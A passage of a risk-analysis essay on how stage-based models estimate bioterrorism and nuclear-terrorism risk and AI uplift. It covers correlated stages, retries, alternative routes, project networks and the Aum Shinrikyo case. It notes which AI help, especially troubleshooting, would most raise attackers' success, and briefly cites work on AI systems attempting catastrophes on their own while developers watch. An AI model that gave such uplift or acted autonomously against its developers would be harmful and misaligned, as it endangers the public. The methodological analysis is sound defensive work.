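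Montague estimated his multiplier by reasoning about the step, not by measuring it, and he limits the claim to new agents that spread by themselves. He accepts that known agents avoid much of the difficulty, though he thinks their consequences would be smaller. He also argues that AI can do little about the hard step because the obstacle is a lack of data about the outside world. His conclusion that controls on access to tools bring little security depends on all of these points. If the hard step is only ten times harder than the rest, or if some actors can do without it, weaker actors become relevant again.

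### AI as a shared cause

Skill and money make stages correlated because they vary from one actor to another. An AI system can be a shared cause in a more direct way, by helping the same actor with several stages. If three hypothetical stages have conditional probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the chance of passing all three is 0.024. A tool that raises each probability by a factor of 1.5 brings the total to 0.081:

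1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

An analyst who tests one stage while holding the other two fixed would report an uplift ratio of 1.5. Treating stages separately understates AI's effect here, whereas multiplying averages overstated it in the two-group example.

How many stages one tool can affect is partly a matter of judgement. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* concludes that a single AI model for designing proteins could make four of seven steps easier. The paper calls its ratings subjective and sorts them into broad verbal categories, so it gives no numbers to multiply. It cites Sandberg and Nelson to argue that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain, which is a fair description if the gains are large. For example, making each of four steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed multiplies the overall chance of success by about 5, as much as removing one step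 that had a 20 percent chance of success.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, quantifies a similar effect using a model with six parameters. When AI improves two of them at once, the estimated annual risk rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. Two gains of about 2.6 times each would multiply to produce this nearly sevenfold increase, but either gain alone would look much less serious.

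People also differ in how well they use a tool. Suppose everyone starts with the same chances at the three stages, but half learn to use the AI system well and double their chance at each stage, while the other half gain nothing. The average chance of success rises by a factor of 1.5 at each stage, but by a factor of (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 over the whole sequence, because the same people gain at every stage. The overall increase would be larger if the people who gained were already more able, and smaller if they were less able.

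The gains can also disappear together. A safeguard that cuts off an actor's access removes the help at all three stages, so the uplift ratio falls from 3.4 to 1, rather than to 2.25 as it would if only one stage lost its help. A misunderstanding repeated throughout the advice could have the same effect, and an actor who tries again with that advice may well fail in the same way.

### When success at one stage makes another harder

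Some shared causes make success more likely at one stage and less likely at another. An actor who hurries may finish an early stage before running out of money or patience, but make mistakes or leave evidence that increase the risk of exposure later. Secrecy can protect a group at every stage but also cut it off from people who could help with the work.

Suppose half of all actors rush, and have a 0.8 chance of passing Stage A and a 0.2 chance of passing Stage B. The careful half have chances of 0.4 and 0.6. The average chances are 0.6 for Stage A and 0.4 for Stage B, which multiply to 0.24. The actual chance of passing both stages is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.20, so multiplying the averages overstates the risk here.

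According to Montague, an actor who tests something in the open has to be able to see the results, but results that are easy for the actor to see are also easy for the authorities to see. He claims that the difficulty of observing the results and the difficulty of avoiding detection always add up to the same total, which is hard to verify. But if reducing one difficulty even tends to increase the other, the stages are negatively dependent.

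Waiting creates a similar trade-off. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker whose chance of success changes from day to day and who acts only when that chance reaches a chosen threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, so waits longer but is more likely to succeed when the attack comes. Suppose the daily chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average, counting the day of the attack, and succeeds 75 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time.

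If each day of waiting also carries a 5 percent risk of discovery, the patient attacker has a lower overall chance of success, at 66 percent compared with 71 percent. If an expert gives only the chance of success "given that an attack occurs," the analyst learns little unless both know how patient the attacker is.

Positive correlation between stages probably matters more in a group that mixes novices with specialists, because their abilities differ so widely. Among actors of similar ability, trade-offs such as haste could matter more. Without data on the same actors at several stages, an analyst has to argue for which effect is stronger.

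### Cox's objection to multiplying risk factors

The same algebra applies to risk formulas that are not built from stages. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence to decide which infrastructure to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that, among other things, the formula does not adjust for correlations among the three factors.

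Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that omitted correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. In an example with invented numbers, threat and vulnerability at Site X are both 0.1 in half of all weeks and both 0.5 in the other half, perhaps because attackers notice when the guards are away. At Site Y, threat is always 0.4 and vulnerability always 0.25. The potential harm is the same at both sites. Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for Site X and 0.10 for Site Y, so the defender protects Site Y. But the true average of threat times vulnerability is higher at Site X, at 0.13 compared with 0.10 at Site Y.

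Attackers who choose when to act will often create this kind of correlation. Estimates of AI risk that multiply the number of actors, their attempts, their chance of success and the resulting damage have the same weakness, because the actors most able to succeed may attempt attacks less often and may be able to cause more damage when they do.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more measured. It found the formula well suited to natural hazards and accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break down risk. For terrorism, it rejected calculating risk by simply multiplying the three factors, because they are typically not independent. It noted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional probability distributions that capture the dependence and multiply those instead. They could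 not so simply represent feedback, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others.

The chain rule still holds, which narrows the dispute. Correlation between stages is a reason to use better probabilities in the product, but feedback casts doubt on using any fixed set, because the probabilities change when the defender acts on them.

### When the estimates share an error

Besides differing between actors, the probabilities can be uncertain because the analyst does not know the right values, and errors in estimating them may also be correlated across stages. An expert who overestimates how easy one stage is may do the same at every stage. Several experts who have read the same few case studies may all make the same mistake, and averaging their estimates would not remove it.

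Suppose an analyst believes that each of five stages has a success probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, with equal chances. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the overall probability lies between about 0.0001 and 0.008 in 94 percent of cases. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all five probabilities are low or all five are high, and the overall probability is either about 0.00003 or about 0.03. The ratio between the top and bottom of the range grows from 64 to 1,024.

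The average also changes, from about 0.003 with independent errors to about 0.016 with perfectly correlated ones. The arithmetic is the same as for strong and weak actors, but both kinds of actor existed in that case, whereas here only one set of probabilities is right and the analyst does not know which.

Standard simulations can hide this problem. In a simple example from the National Academies review of the 2006 government model, the analyst gives every branch of an event tree its own probability distribution, draws a value from each, and repeats the process many times to get a mean and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the analyst draws each value independently when the underlying errors are shared, that range will be too narrow, and running the simulation more times won't correct it.

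Copulas offer a repair. Clemen and Reilly (1999) explain that, under suitable mathematical conditions, a joint probability density is the product of the separate densities and one further term, the copula density:

f(x1, …, xn) = f1(x1) × … × fn(xn) × c(F1(x1), …, Fn(xn))

Each f is the density for one uncertain quantity, and each F is the probability that the quantity falls at or below a given value. If the quantities are independent, c equals 1 and the formula becomes the product of the densities. The formula lets an analyst keep each expert's estimate for each stage and add the dependence separately. But someone still has to decide how strong the dependence is, and there is little evidence on this for weapons acquisition. Running the model with no, moderate and strong correlation at least shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

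### Does dividing actors into tiers solve the problem?

Defenders of stage models can answer much of this by sorting actors into tiers, such as novices, trained specialists and states, and estimating every stage separately for each tier. Some current estimates of AI risk do this. In the two-group example, the analyst calculates 0.8^5 for strong actors and 0.05^5 for weak ones, weights the results by each tier's share of attempts, and adds them. This gives the correct answer because the correlation between stages came entirely from mixing the two groups.

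Tiers also make the results more useful to policymakers, who can learn more from a report that AI raises novices' chance of success 32-fold and leaves specialists' chance unchanged than from a single ratio of 1.003.

Real tiers are less uniform than the groups in the example. Suppose that novices have an average chance of 0.05 at each of five stages, but that 90 percent of them have a chance of 0.03 and 10 percent have a chance of 0.23. Using the average gives about 3 in 10 million for the whole sequence, but the true figure is about 64 in a million, roughly 200 times as high. The error hardly affects the overall risk if strong actors attempt attacks as often as novices do, but it matters a great deal if strong actors rarely try, because most of the risk then comes from novices.

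How much variation an analyst can ignore depends on the number of stages. When every actor has the same chance at each of n stages and these chances vary only a little within the tier, the true figure is approximately the following multiple of the naive one:

1 + [n × (n − 1) / 2] × (standard deviation / mean)^2

With five stages, the analyst understates the risk by about a tenth if the standard deviation is 10 percent of the mean. If it is 30 percent, the true risk is nearly twice the estimate. Narrower tiers reduce the error, but the analyst then needs more estimates and has less evidence for each.

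Experts may also answer a different question from the one the model requires. An expert asked for a novice's chance of passing Stage 4 may picture a typical novice and say 0.05. But 98 percent of the novices in the last example who have passed three stages belong to the abler tenth, so the correct answer is about 0.23. Including the word "novice" in the question will not fix this, because people revise their estimates very little for successes they only imagine. An analyst can help by describing what the actor has already achieved and asking what sort of novice would have got that far.

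Analysts can also easily call a probability conditional without making clear what it is conditional on. In a passage quoted by Brown and Cox, Ezell and colleagues, who defended the use of Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, assumed that all probabilities are conditional on the analyst's current knowledge. Brown and Cox reply that attackers act on their own knowledge, which the analyst may lack. In a stage model, the conditions must also include success at the earlier stages, and a tier label provides only part of that information.

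## Repeated attempts and returns to earlier stages

A stage probability also needs a unit. "A 50 percent chance at this stage" can mean 50 percent per attempt, per month of work or per project, and these can give very different overall probabilities. If Mueller's 50 percent is the chance that a group ever overcomes a barrier, its chance of overcoming all 20 is about one in a million, as he calculated. Suppose instead that 50 percent is the chance per attempt, and that each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of ending the project. The group then has a 91 percent chance of eventually overcoming each barrier and a 15 percent chance of overcoming all 20. That is probably too high, because some failures, such as those that put the group's members in prison, rule out another attempt.

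Murray and colleagues count attempts explicitly in their model, as does *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which separates the number of attempts per actor per year from the chance that an attempt succeeds. This works only if the experts also estimate the chance of success for a single attempt. Suppose an actor makes three independent attempts a year, each with a 0.2 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 0.49. If an expert answers 0.49 because they are thinking of the whole year, and the analyst then multiplies by three attempts, the model predicts about 1.5 successes a year instead of 0.6.

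### Retrying until success or discovery

If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2, five attempts give a 0.67 chance of success and ten give 0.89. The formula takes for granted that the actor gets to make all n attempts. A more realistic version lets each failure end the project with probability d, because the authorities notice, the money runs out or the group gives up. Call the chance of eventual success S. The actor either succeeds at the first attempt, or fails, survives the failure and faces the same prospects again:

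S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

The next table applies this to a hypothetical stage with p = 0.2 and d = 0.1, and to two ways AI might help.

| Effect of AI | p | d | Chance of eventual success | Uplift ratio for one attempt | Uplift ratio for the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Doubles p | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 2 | 1.22 |
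| Halves d | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.17 |

In the second row, a test that gives each participant one attempt would measure an uplift ratio of 2, although the actor's chance of eventually passing the stage rises by only 22 percent. In the third row, AI halves the time each attempt takes, which roughly halves the risk of discovery per attempt if that risk grows with time. The one-attempt test would show no uplift here because p has not changed.

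The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on one attempt divided by d. Halving d therefore always doubles the odds, however hard the stage is. At a much harder stage, with p = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the actor has a 0.09 chance of eventual success, and either doubling p or halving d raises it to about 0.17. At that stage, a single-attempt test gives nearly the right ratio for doubling p but does not detect the effect of halving d.

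Retries can also change which stage is the bottleneck. Suppose Stage A has the values in the table's first row, while Stage B has a 0.5 chance of success and allows only one attempt. Stage A would look harder in tests of single attempts, but Stage B is harder over the whole project. Doubling Stage B's chance of success per attempt would therefore help the actor far more than doubling Stage A's.

### Failures with a common cause

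These formulas assume that failed attempts fail by chance. Some do, but an actor who has misunderstood the problem will keep failing for the same reason. The outcomes of that actor's attempts are therefore correlated, as the outcomes of different stages are when they depend on the same ability.

Suppose that half of all actors misunderstand something essential and can never succeed, while the other half have a 0.4 chance on each attempt. The average chance on a first attempt is 0.2, as before. After ten attempts, only 50 percent of actors have succeeded, compared with 89 percent if attempts were independent. Each failure is evidence that the actor belongs to the first half. Among actors who have failed five times, the chance of success on the sixth attempt is about 3 percent.

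Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result in *When More Sampling Hurts*, a study of AI systems that answer the same question many times. If the true chance of success varies from case to case around an average of s, the share of cases with at least one success in n attempts is at most 1 − (1 − s)^n. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share with no success after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). After nine attempts that is 10 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for nine independent attempts at the average chance of 0.5. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this slow improvement to the cases whose chance of success is close to zero.

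Tests of AI agents show the same pattern. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through 280 chains of 20 successive software requests. The agents completed 38 to 67 percent of the chains on their first attempt, and 60 to 84 percent in at least one of eight attempts. If every chain had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the agents should have completed about 98 percent or more at least once in eight attempts. Every model failed every attempt at 19 of the chains. In *Bank-World* (2026), each of four models failed all eight attempts at between five and eight of the 25 banking tasks.

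The coding results also provide some support for stage models. Within a single attempt, an agent's chance of a first failure stayed roughly constant from one request to the next. Compounding that rate over 20 requests overestimated the share of chains completed without failure by at most three percentage points. Because the rate came from the same runs, this result shows how well a constant rate fits those runs, not how well it would predict new ones. The equivalent formula for retries fit badly.

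Bay and Yearick find that an AI system's attempts at the same problem are nearly independent, so most of the shortfall in their data comes from some problems being harder than others. People remember their previous attempts, which can help or hurt later ones.

### Finding out what went wrong

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for attempts whose chances change after a failure. Its subject is AI agents that keep the record of a failed attempt in view and make more errors on the next one because of it. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p0 and every later one with probability p1, the chance of success within K attempts is:

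p0 + (1 − p0) × [1 − (1 − p1)^(K − 1)]

Suppose an actor makes up to five attempts, the first with a 0.2 chance of success and each later one with a chance of p1 if the earlier ones failed. If failure teaches the actor nothing and does no damage, p1 is also 0.2 and the chance of succeeding at least once is 0.67. If the actor becomes fixed on a wrong idea and p1 falls to 0.05, that chance is 0.35. If the actor learns from the first failure and p1 rises to 0.4, it is 0.90. A test of first attempts would give 0.2 in all three cases.

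An AI system that helps people diagnose their errors may therefore matter more than one that gives them better instructions. In the earlier example, half of the actors misunderstand something essential. If each failure has a 0.1 probability of ending the project, 43 percent of all actors eventually succeed without AI. AI could help them in three hypothetical ways. Better instructions would raise the chance of success per attempt from 0.4 to 0.6 for actors who already understand the problem. An advance warning would correct the misunderstanding in 30 percent of the affected actors before they start. Troubleshooting would give each affected actor who continues after a failure a 30 percent chance of correcting the misunderstanding.

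| Kind of help | Success on the first attempt | Uplift ratio, first attempt | Eventual success | Uplift ratio, project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – | 0.43 | – |
| Better instructions | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Advance warning | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| Troubleshooting | 0.20 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |

The kinds of help rank in the opposite order when judged by eventual success instead of first attempts. Better instructions mostly help people who would have succeeded anyway after a few more tries. Troubleshooting helps more than the advance warning because it offers another chance to catch the error after every failure.

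The result depends on how common lasting misunderstandings are. If only 5 percent of actors had one, the ratio for better instructions would still be 1.08, but the ratio for troubleshooting would be only 1.04. GovAI gives some reason to expect that diagnosis matters, since it says that adapting a written procedure after a failure takes trial and error, which non-experts find difficult. But an AI system can misdiagnose a problem, and an actor who trusts the wrong explanation may waste several attempts on it.

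### When a late failure sends work back

The retries discussed so far repeat the same stage. In technical projects, a failure at a late stage often reveals a fault in earlier work, so people return to the earlier stage to fix it. Engineers treat this as normal. The National Academies built their 2018 report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, around the design-build-test cycle. In the definition quoted in Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018), people design a prototype, build it, test it and use what they learn from its flaws to make a better design. The committee used the cycle to judge which new technologies deserved concern. It had no information about particular actors and did not estimate the likelihood of harm, so the report offers a structure for a model but no probabilities.

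A Markov chain can represent such a cycle as a series of moves between states, where the probability of each move depends only on the project's current state. In an invented example, a project has three stages. At Stages 1 and 2 it moves forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends. At Stage 3 it succeeds with probability 0.2, returns to Stage 1 with probability 0.7 and ends with probability 0.1.

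An analyst who counts every return as a failure gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. With the return arrow, the chance S of eventual success satisfies:

S = 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.7 × S)

This gives S = 0.374, more than twice the one-pass figure. The arrow also changes what each kind of help is worth:

| Change | Chance in one pass | Uplift ratio | Chance with the return arrow | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
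| None | 0.162 | – | 0.374 | – |
| Stage 1 becomes certain | 0.180 | 1.11 | 0.486 | 1.30 |
| Success at Stage 3 doubles to 0.4, and returns fall to 0.5 | 0.324 | 2.00 | 0.545 | 1.46 |
| Work returns to Stage 2 instead of Stage 1 | 0.162 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 1.17 |

Making Stage 1 certain raises the chance of success by only 11 percent in a single pass, but by 30 percent with the return arrow, because the project may go through Stage 1 several times and benefits each time. In the last row, the actor diagnoses the fault better and sees that it lies in Stage 2, so the actor doesn't need to repeat Stage 1. This raises the overall chance of success by 17 percent, even though no stage has become easier.

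Defenders of stage models can reply that the chain rule copes with loops if the analyst defines the stages differently. The chance of ever reaching Stage 3 is 0.81. The chance of eventual success for a project that has reached it is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.374 = 0.462, and 0.81 × 0.462 gives the correct total of 0.374. The arithmetic is right, but the stages are no longer separable, because the 0.462 includes the chance of getting through Stages 1 and 2 again. If AI makes success at Stage 1 certain, the 0.462 rises to 0.541 with no change in the work at Stage 3, so an analyst who updates only the Stage 1 figure will underestimate the effect.

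Loops also expose a weakness in recording each stage as a pass or a fail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that its models do not capture how a partial success or failure at one step can lower the chance of success at a later one. Flawed work can pass Stage 1 and cause a failure at Stage 3. If the actor blames Stage 3 and retries it without fixing the flaw, the next attempt will fail too.

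The simple chain is also unrealistic, because it gives the project the same chances on the fifth pass as on the first, whereas real groups learn, tire and run short of money. An analyst can add separate states for "first pass" and "later pass", but then needs evidence for each new probability.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failures and changes of plan

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the chemical and biological programmes behind the cult's attacks, drawing on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of whom were in prison.

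Aum Shinrikyo stopped, restarted and changed its weapons work rather than passing once through a list of stages. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, police arrested three of the group's leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons work, but a senior member said the group expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992 with a different project. When that failed to cause casualties, it returned to the earlier project in 1993 and failed again. Meanwhile, it pursued chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. A model that counted the 1990 shutdown as the end of an attempt would leave out all of this later work.

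Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints the study's summary observations, several of them about persistence. Repeated accidents in both programmes did not deter the group, and significant failures preceded or accompanied its successes. Danzig and his co-authors conclude that failures by such a group may be a warning of later success, not just a comfort. They also found that the police were remarkably lax, but that even intermittent or anticipated police action greatly disrupted the work.

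The biological programme shows that persistence achieves little when a group does not work out what has gone wrong. Bleek's most plausible explanation is that the programme failed at an early stage and the group carried on with the later ones anyway. In one case, it went ahead although its own test had shown no effect. According to the study's summary, the group was poorly placed to find such errors. Its leaders did most of the key work themselves to keep it secret, which limited the skills available, and the hierarchy gave control to people who were not well placed to judge the programmes. Better diagnosis might not have been enough, because Bleek thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped the programme even if the group had overcome the first.

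Fox News reported that Danzig, at the launch of the study, compared such groups to players of Russian roulette, who may fire blank after blank until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded." The comparison matches the formula for independent attempts, in which enough tries make success almost certain. It fits Aum's chemical programme better than its biological one, because the biological attempts may never have had any chance of success.

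Aum is also a single case, which researchers studied closely because one of its programmes succeeded. Groups that gave up after one failure leave much less to study. The case shows that a group can survive repeated failures and change its plans, but not how often groups do so.

### What limits the number of attempts

Trial and error takes time and money, and it creates opportunities for discovery. If an actor can make at most n attempts, and each failure still ends the project with probability d, the chance of success is:

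S × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^n]

S is the chance of success with no limit on attempts. When p = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a limit of three attempts lowers that chance from 0.71 to 0.45. Under the same limit, doubling p raises the chance from 0.45 to 0.73, an uplift ratio of 1.64, so a single-attempt test is less misleading when few attempts are possible.

The value of speed depends on what limits the number of attempts. If money for materials allows only three, halving d raises the chance of success only from 0.45 to 0.47. If a deadline limits them, working twice as fast both halves d and allows six attempts, raising the chance to 0.67. At very hard stages, even many attempts may achieve little. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which models repeated security assessments, points out that a very small chance of success can be a practical barrier even though unlimited attempts would eventually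 succeed. With p = 0.001, for example, 20 attempts give a chance of about 2 percent.

Would-be attackers may lose morale before they run out of money. GovAI defines its probability of laboratory success for a given level of effort and separately estimates how long attackers persevere. Of those who put in at least one month, it estimates that 32 percent would continue for three months, 16 percent for six, 8 percent for twelve and 4 percent for 24. These estimates have wide ranges. They are judgements based on past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, with data such as gym membership as a rough check. GovAI infers that AI may not raise novices' overall success rate by much unless it helps people who would otherwise stop after three to six months. On the same estimates, a tool that cut a twelve-month project to three months would quadruple the share of actors who last long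 enough to finish.

The estimates also imply that d changes over time. About 43 percent of the remaining actors would quit each month between the first and third months, but only about 6 percent a month in the second year. This can happen without any actor becoming more determined, because the least committed leave first. An analyst who measures d among beginners will therefore underestimate how long the most persistent actors continue.

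Failures can also alert the authorities to other actors. *Safety Cases* (2024), which concerns catastrophes that AI systems might cause on their own, rejects the formula for independent attempts partly because developers may notice a failed attempt and make the next one less likely to succeed. Police and regulators can react in the same way, so one group's failure may lower p for every group that follows. But they do not always react. Bleek reports that police took samples near an Aum building after neighbours complained, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

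Returns to earlier stages use up time fastest because each one repeats several stages. In the three-stage example, an actor who can make only two passes has a 0.25 chance of success, compared with 0.37 for one who can continue indefinitely. If each pass took six months, GovAI's estimates imply that half of the actors who lasted through the first pass would give up before the end of the second.

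## Alternative routes and attackers who switch between them

A group that keeps failing at one stage may be able to try another method. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, pursued chemical weapons while its biological work was failing. A single programme may also have several routes through a stage, and an analyst who lists only one will usually underestimate the chance of success. The same analyst may overestimate the effect of AI, because help with one route makes less difference to an actor who already has others.

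### Several routes through one stage

An actor who can try every route fails at the stage only if all of them fail. If there are m routes, which succeed independently with probabilities p1 to pm, the OR-gate formula becomes:

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pm)

Suppose a stage has three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success. All three fail with probability 0.9^3 = 0.729, so an actor who tries them all passes the stage with probability 0.271. An analyst who enters 0.1 for the stage is using little more than a third of the true probability.

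If AI then raises one route from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of passing the stage rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.433. The uplift ratio for the stage is 1.6, although a test of that route alone would give 3. The ratio is lower mainly because the actor already had a 0.271 chance without AI. Overlap between routes lowers it further, because in 19 percent of cases at least one of the other two would have worked anyway.

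| Effect of AI | Chance of passing the stage | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | – |
| Raises one route to 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| Adds a fourth route with a 0.3 chance | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Raises all three routes to 0.3 | 0.66 | 2.4 |

When every route is unlikely to work, the chance that more than one would work hardly matters, so the chance of passing the stage is close to the sum of the routes' chances. The uplift ratio then depends on how much of that sum came from the route AI helps with. If AI triples the chance of a route that supplied a third of the original sum, the ratio is about 1.67, and if the route supplied a tenth, the ratio is about 1.2.

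### Actors who can try only one route

Few groups have the money and people to try every route. The OR-gate formula overstates the chances of an actor who has to pick one route and stay with it. That actor's chance of completing the stage is the chance of succeeding by the chosen route, which will be the best one if the actor chooses well.

In Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, each attempt follows one of four routes, with chances of success of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. The next table shows how much the results depend on how a group uses these routes, keeping his other numbers fixed. The last column gives the uplift ratio if AI doubles the chance of success on the best route, from 0.3 to 0.6.

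| How a group uses the routes | Chance of acquisition | Ten-year risk of an attack | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one route, chosen with Bunn's probabilities | 0.20 | 29% | 1.45 |
| Always follows the best route | 0.30 | 41% | 2 |
| Tries all four, independently | 0.57 | 65% | 1.32 |

Groups that try every route have the highest chance of success, but help with one route raises that chance by the smallest proportion. Groups that always follow the best route gain the full factor of two.

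For a group that follows only the best route, help with any other route matters only if it changes which route is best. Suppose one route has a 0.25 chance of success and another has 0.1. If AI doubles the weaker route's chance to 0.2, the group stays with the stronger route and the uplift ratio is 1, although a test of the weaker route would show a doubling. If AI triples the weaker route's chance to 0.3, the group switches and the ratio is 1.2.

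### Routes that fail for the same reason

The OR-gate formula also misleads if the same lack of skill, money or secrecy defeats an actor on every route.

Suppose all three routes through a stage require a skill that only 20 percent of actors have. Actors with the skill have a 0.5 chance on each route, and the rest have none. Each route still has an average chance of 0.1, but the chance of passing the stage is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^3) = 0.175, instead of the 0.271 that independent routes would give. It would be 0.1 if the routes always succeeded or failed together, and 0.3 if each route worked only for a different tenth of actors. An average chance of 0.1 on each route is therefore compatible with any chance of passing the stage from 0.1 to 0.3.

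When attackers differ in ability, combining average probabilities across routes therefore overstates the risk, the opposite of its effect across stages. In a model with both alternative routes and successive stages, the error across stages can easily be larger. If two successive stages each have these three routes and need the same skill, the true chance of passing both is 0.2 × 0.875^2 = 0.153. The OR-gate formula with average probabilities gives 0.271^2 = 0.073, about half the true figure.

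A shared weakness also makes tests of single routes more informative. If AI gave every actor the missing skill, the probability of success would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 for each route and from 0.175 to 0.875 for the stage. Both increase fivefold, so a test of any one route would give the right ratio for the stage.

### Alternatives that became successive steps

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had the resources to pursue several methods of producing bomb material at once. It did so because its leaders did not know which would work on a large scale. In 1942 an analyst would have drawn these methods as alternatives joined by an OR-gate. By 1945 the project was running some of the plants in series, with one plant passing partly processed material to another for finishing, so those methods had become successive steps that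 belong under an AND-gate.

Linking the methods helped because no single plant then had to do the whole job. Suppose two methods each have a 0.3 chance of doing a job alone (the numbers are invented). If they are kept separate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51. If each has a 0.9 chance of doing half the job, linking them raises the chance of success to 0.81. An analyst who noticed the new arrangement but kept the old probabilities would multiply 0.3 by 0.3 and get 0.09.

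A model that records each route only as a pass or a fail cannot represent an attacker who might succeed by combining two routes that each partly failed. The history of the Manhattan Project shows that the structure of an effort can change while the work is under way. But the project cost about two billion dollars at the time and employed more than 100,000 people, and a small group would rarely have the money and staff to build two incomplete solutions and join them.

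### Projects whose tasks overlap

Engineers plan large projects with diagrams that allow for overlapping tasks and alternative methods, and some researchers have applied these diagrams to weapons programmes. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, treat a state's effort to build a first small batch of weapons as an industrial project. They estimate the time, labour, energy and money each task needs, both at a normal pace and when rushed, and calculate the earliest possible completion date at two levels of resources. The planner in their model can choose faster technologies that use more of the scarce resources, can spend more to speed up critical tasks, and may be able to skip some steps.

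Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary’s Project*, set out the general mathematics. A task can begin only when the tasks it depends on are complete. If a task leads from milestone i to milestone j, then:

time of j ≥ time of i + normal duration − time saved by spending more + delay imposed by an opponent

The earliest completion time is the length of the longest path through the diagram, called the critical path. Delaying a task that is not on this path doesn't change the completion time unless the delay exceeds the task's slack.

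In a hypothetical project, Task A takes six months and Task B takes ten. They run at the same time, and Task C, which takes four months, begins when both are finished. The project takes 14 months, but an analyst who assumed the tasks ran one after another would expect 20.

| Effect of AI | Months to completion | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – |
| Halves the time for A | 14 | 0 |
| Halves the time for B | 10 | 4 |
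| Halves the time for C | 12 | 2 |
| Halves the time for both A and B | 9 | 5 |

Help with Task A alone saves no time, because the project still has to wait for B. Once AI has also shortened B, the same help saves a month. Saving time can also raise the chance of success. If the authorities have a 3 percent chance of discovering the project each month, the project has a 65 percent chance of staying hidden for 14 months and a 74 percent chance for ten.

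*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) adds an opponent who has limited means of delaying tasks and uses them to postpone completion as long as possible. The planner sees each delay and reorganises the work to finish as early as possible. In the invented example, suppose the planner could replace Task B with another method that takes 12 months. A six-month delay to B would push completion from 14 months to 20 if the planner kept the original method. If the planner switches at the start, the project finishes in 16 months, so the opponent gains only two.

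Alternative methods also make the opponent's choice harder to calculate. Brown and colleagues proved in 2005 that even finding the planner's best response to one set of delays can belong to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. This need not matter in practice, since standard software solved the 2009 model in a few minutes on a personal computer.

Project networks are closer than a single list of stages to how large programmes work, but the models by Harney, Brown and their colleagues calculate only how soon a project could finish, assuming that every task eventually succeeds. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) allows for uncertain durations, but its planner also tries to minimise time. An analyst who wants a probability of success has to add the chance that a task fails permanently. Assuming that the planner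 sees every delay and responds perfectly is also cautious on the opponent's part, since real programmes may respond slowly or badly.

### The dispute over the 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The debate over the 17-stage model that the United States Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used in 2006 centred on attackers who adapt. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes the model as an event tree that runs from left to right and connects loosely to separate models of the consequences. Some branches represent chance events and others represent attackers' decisions, and the department used probabilities supplied by experts for both.

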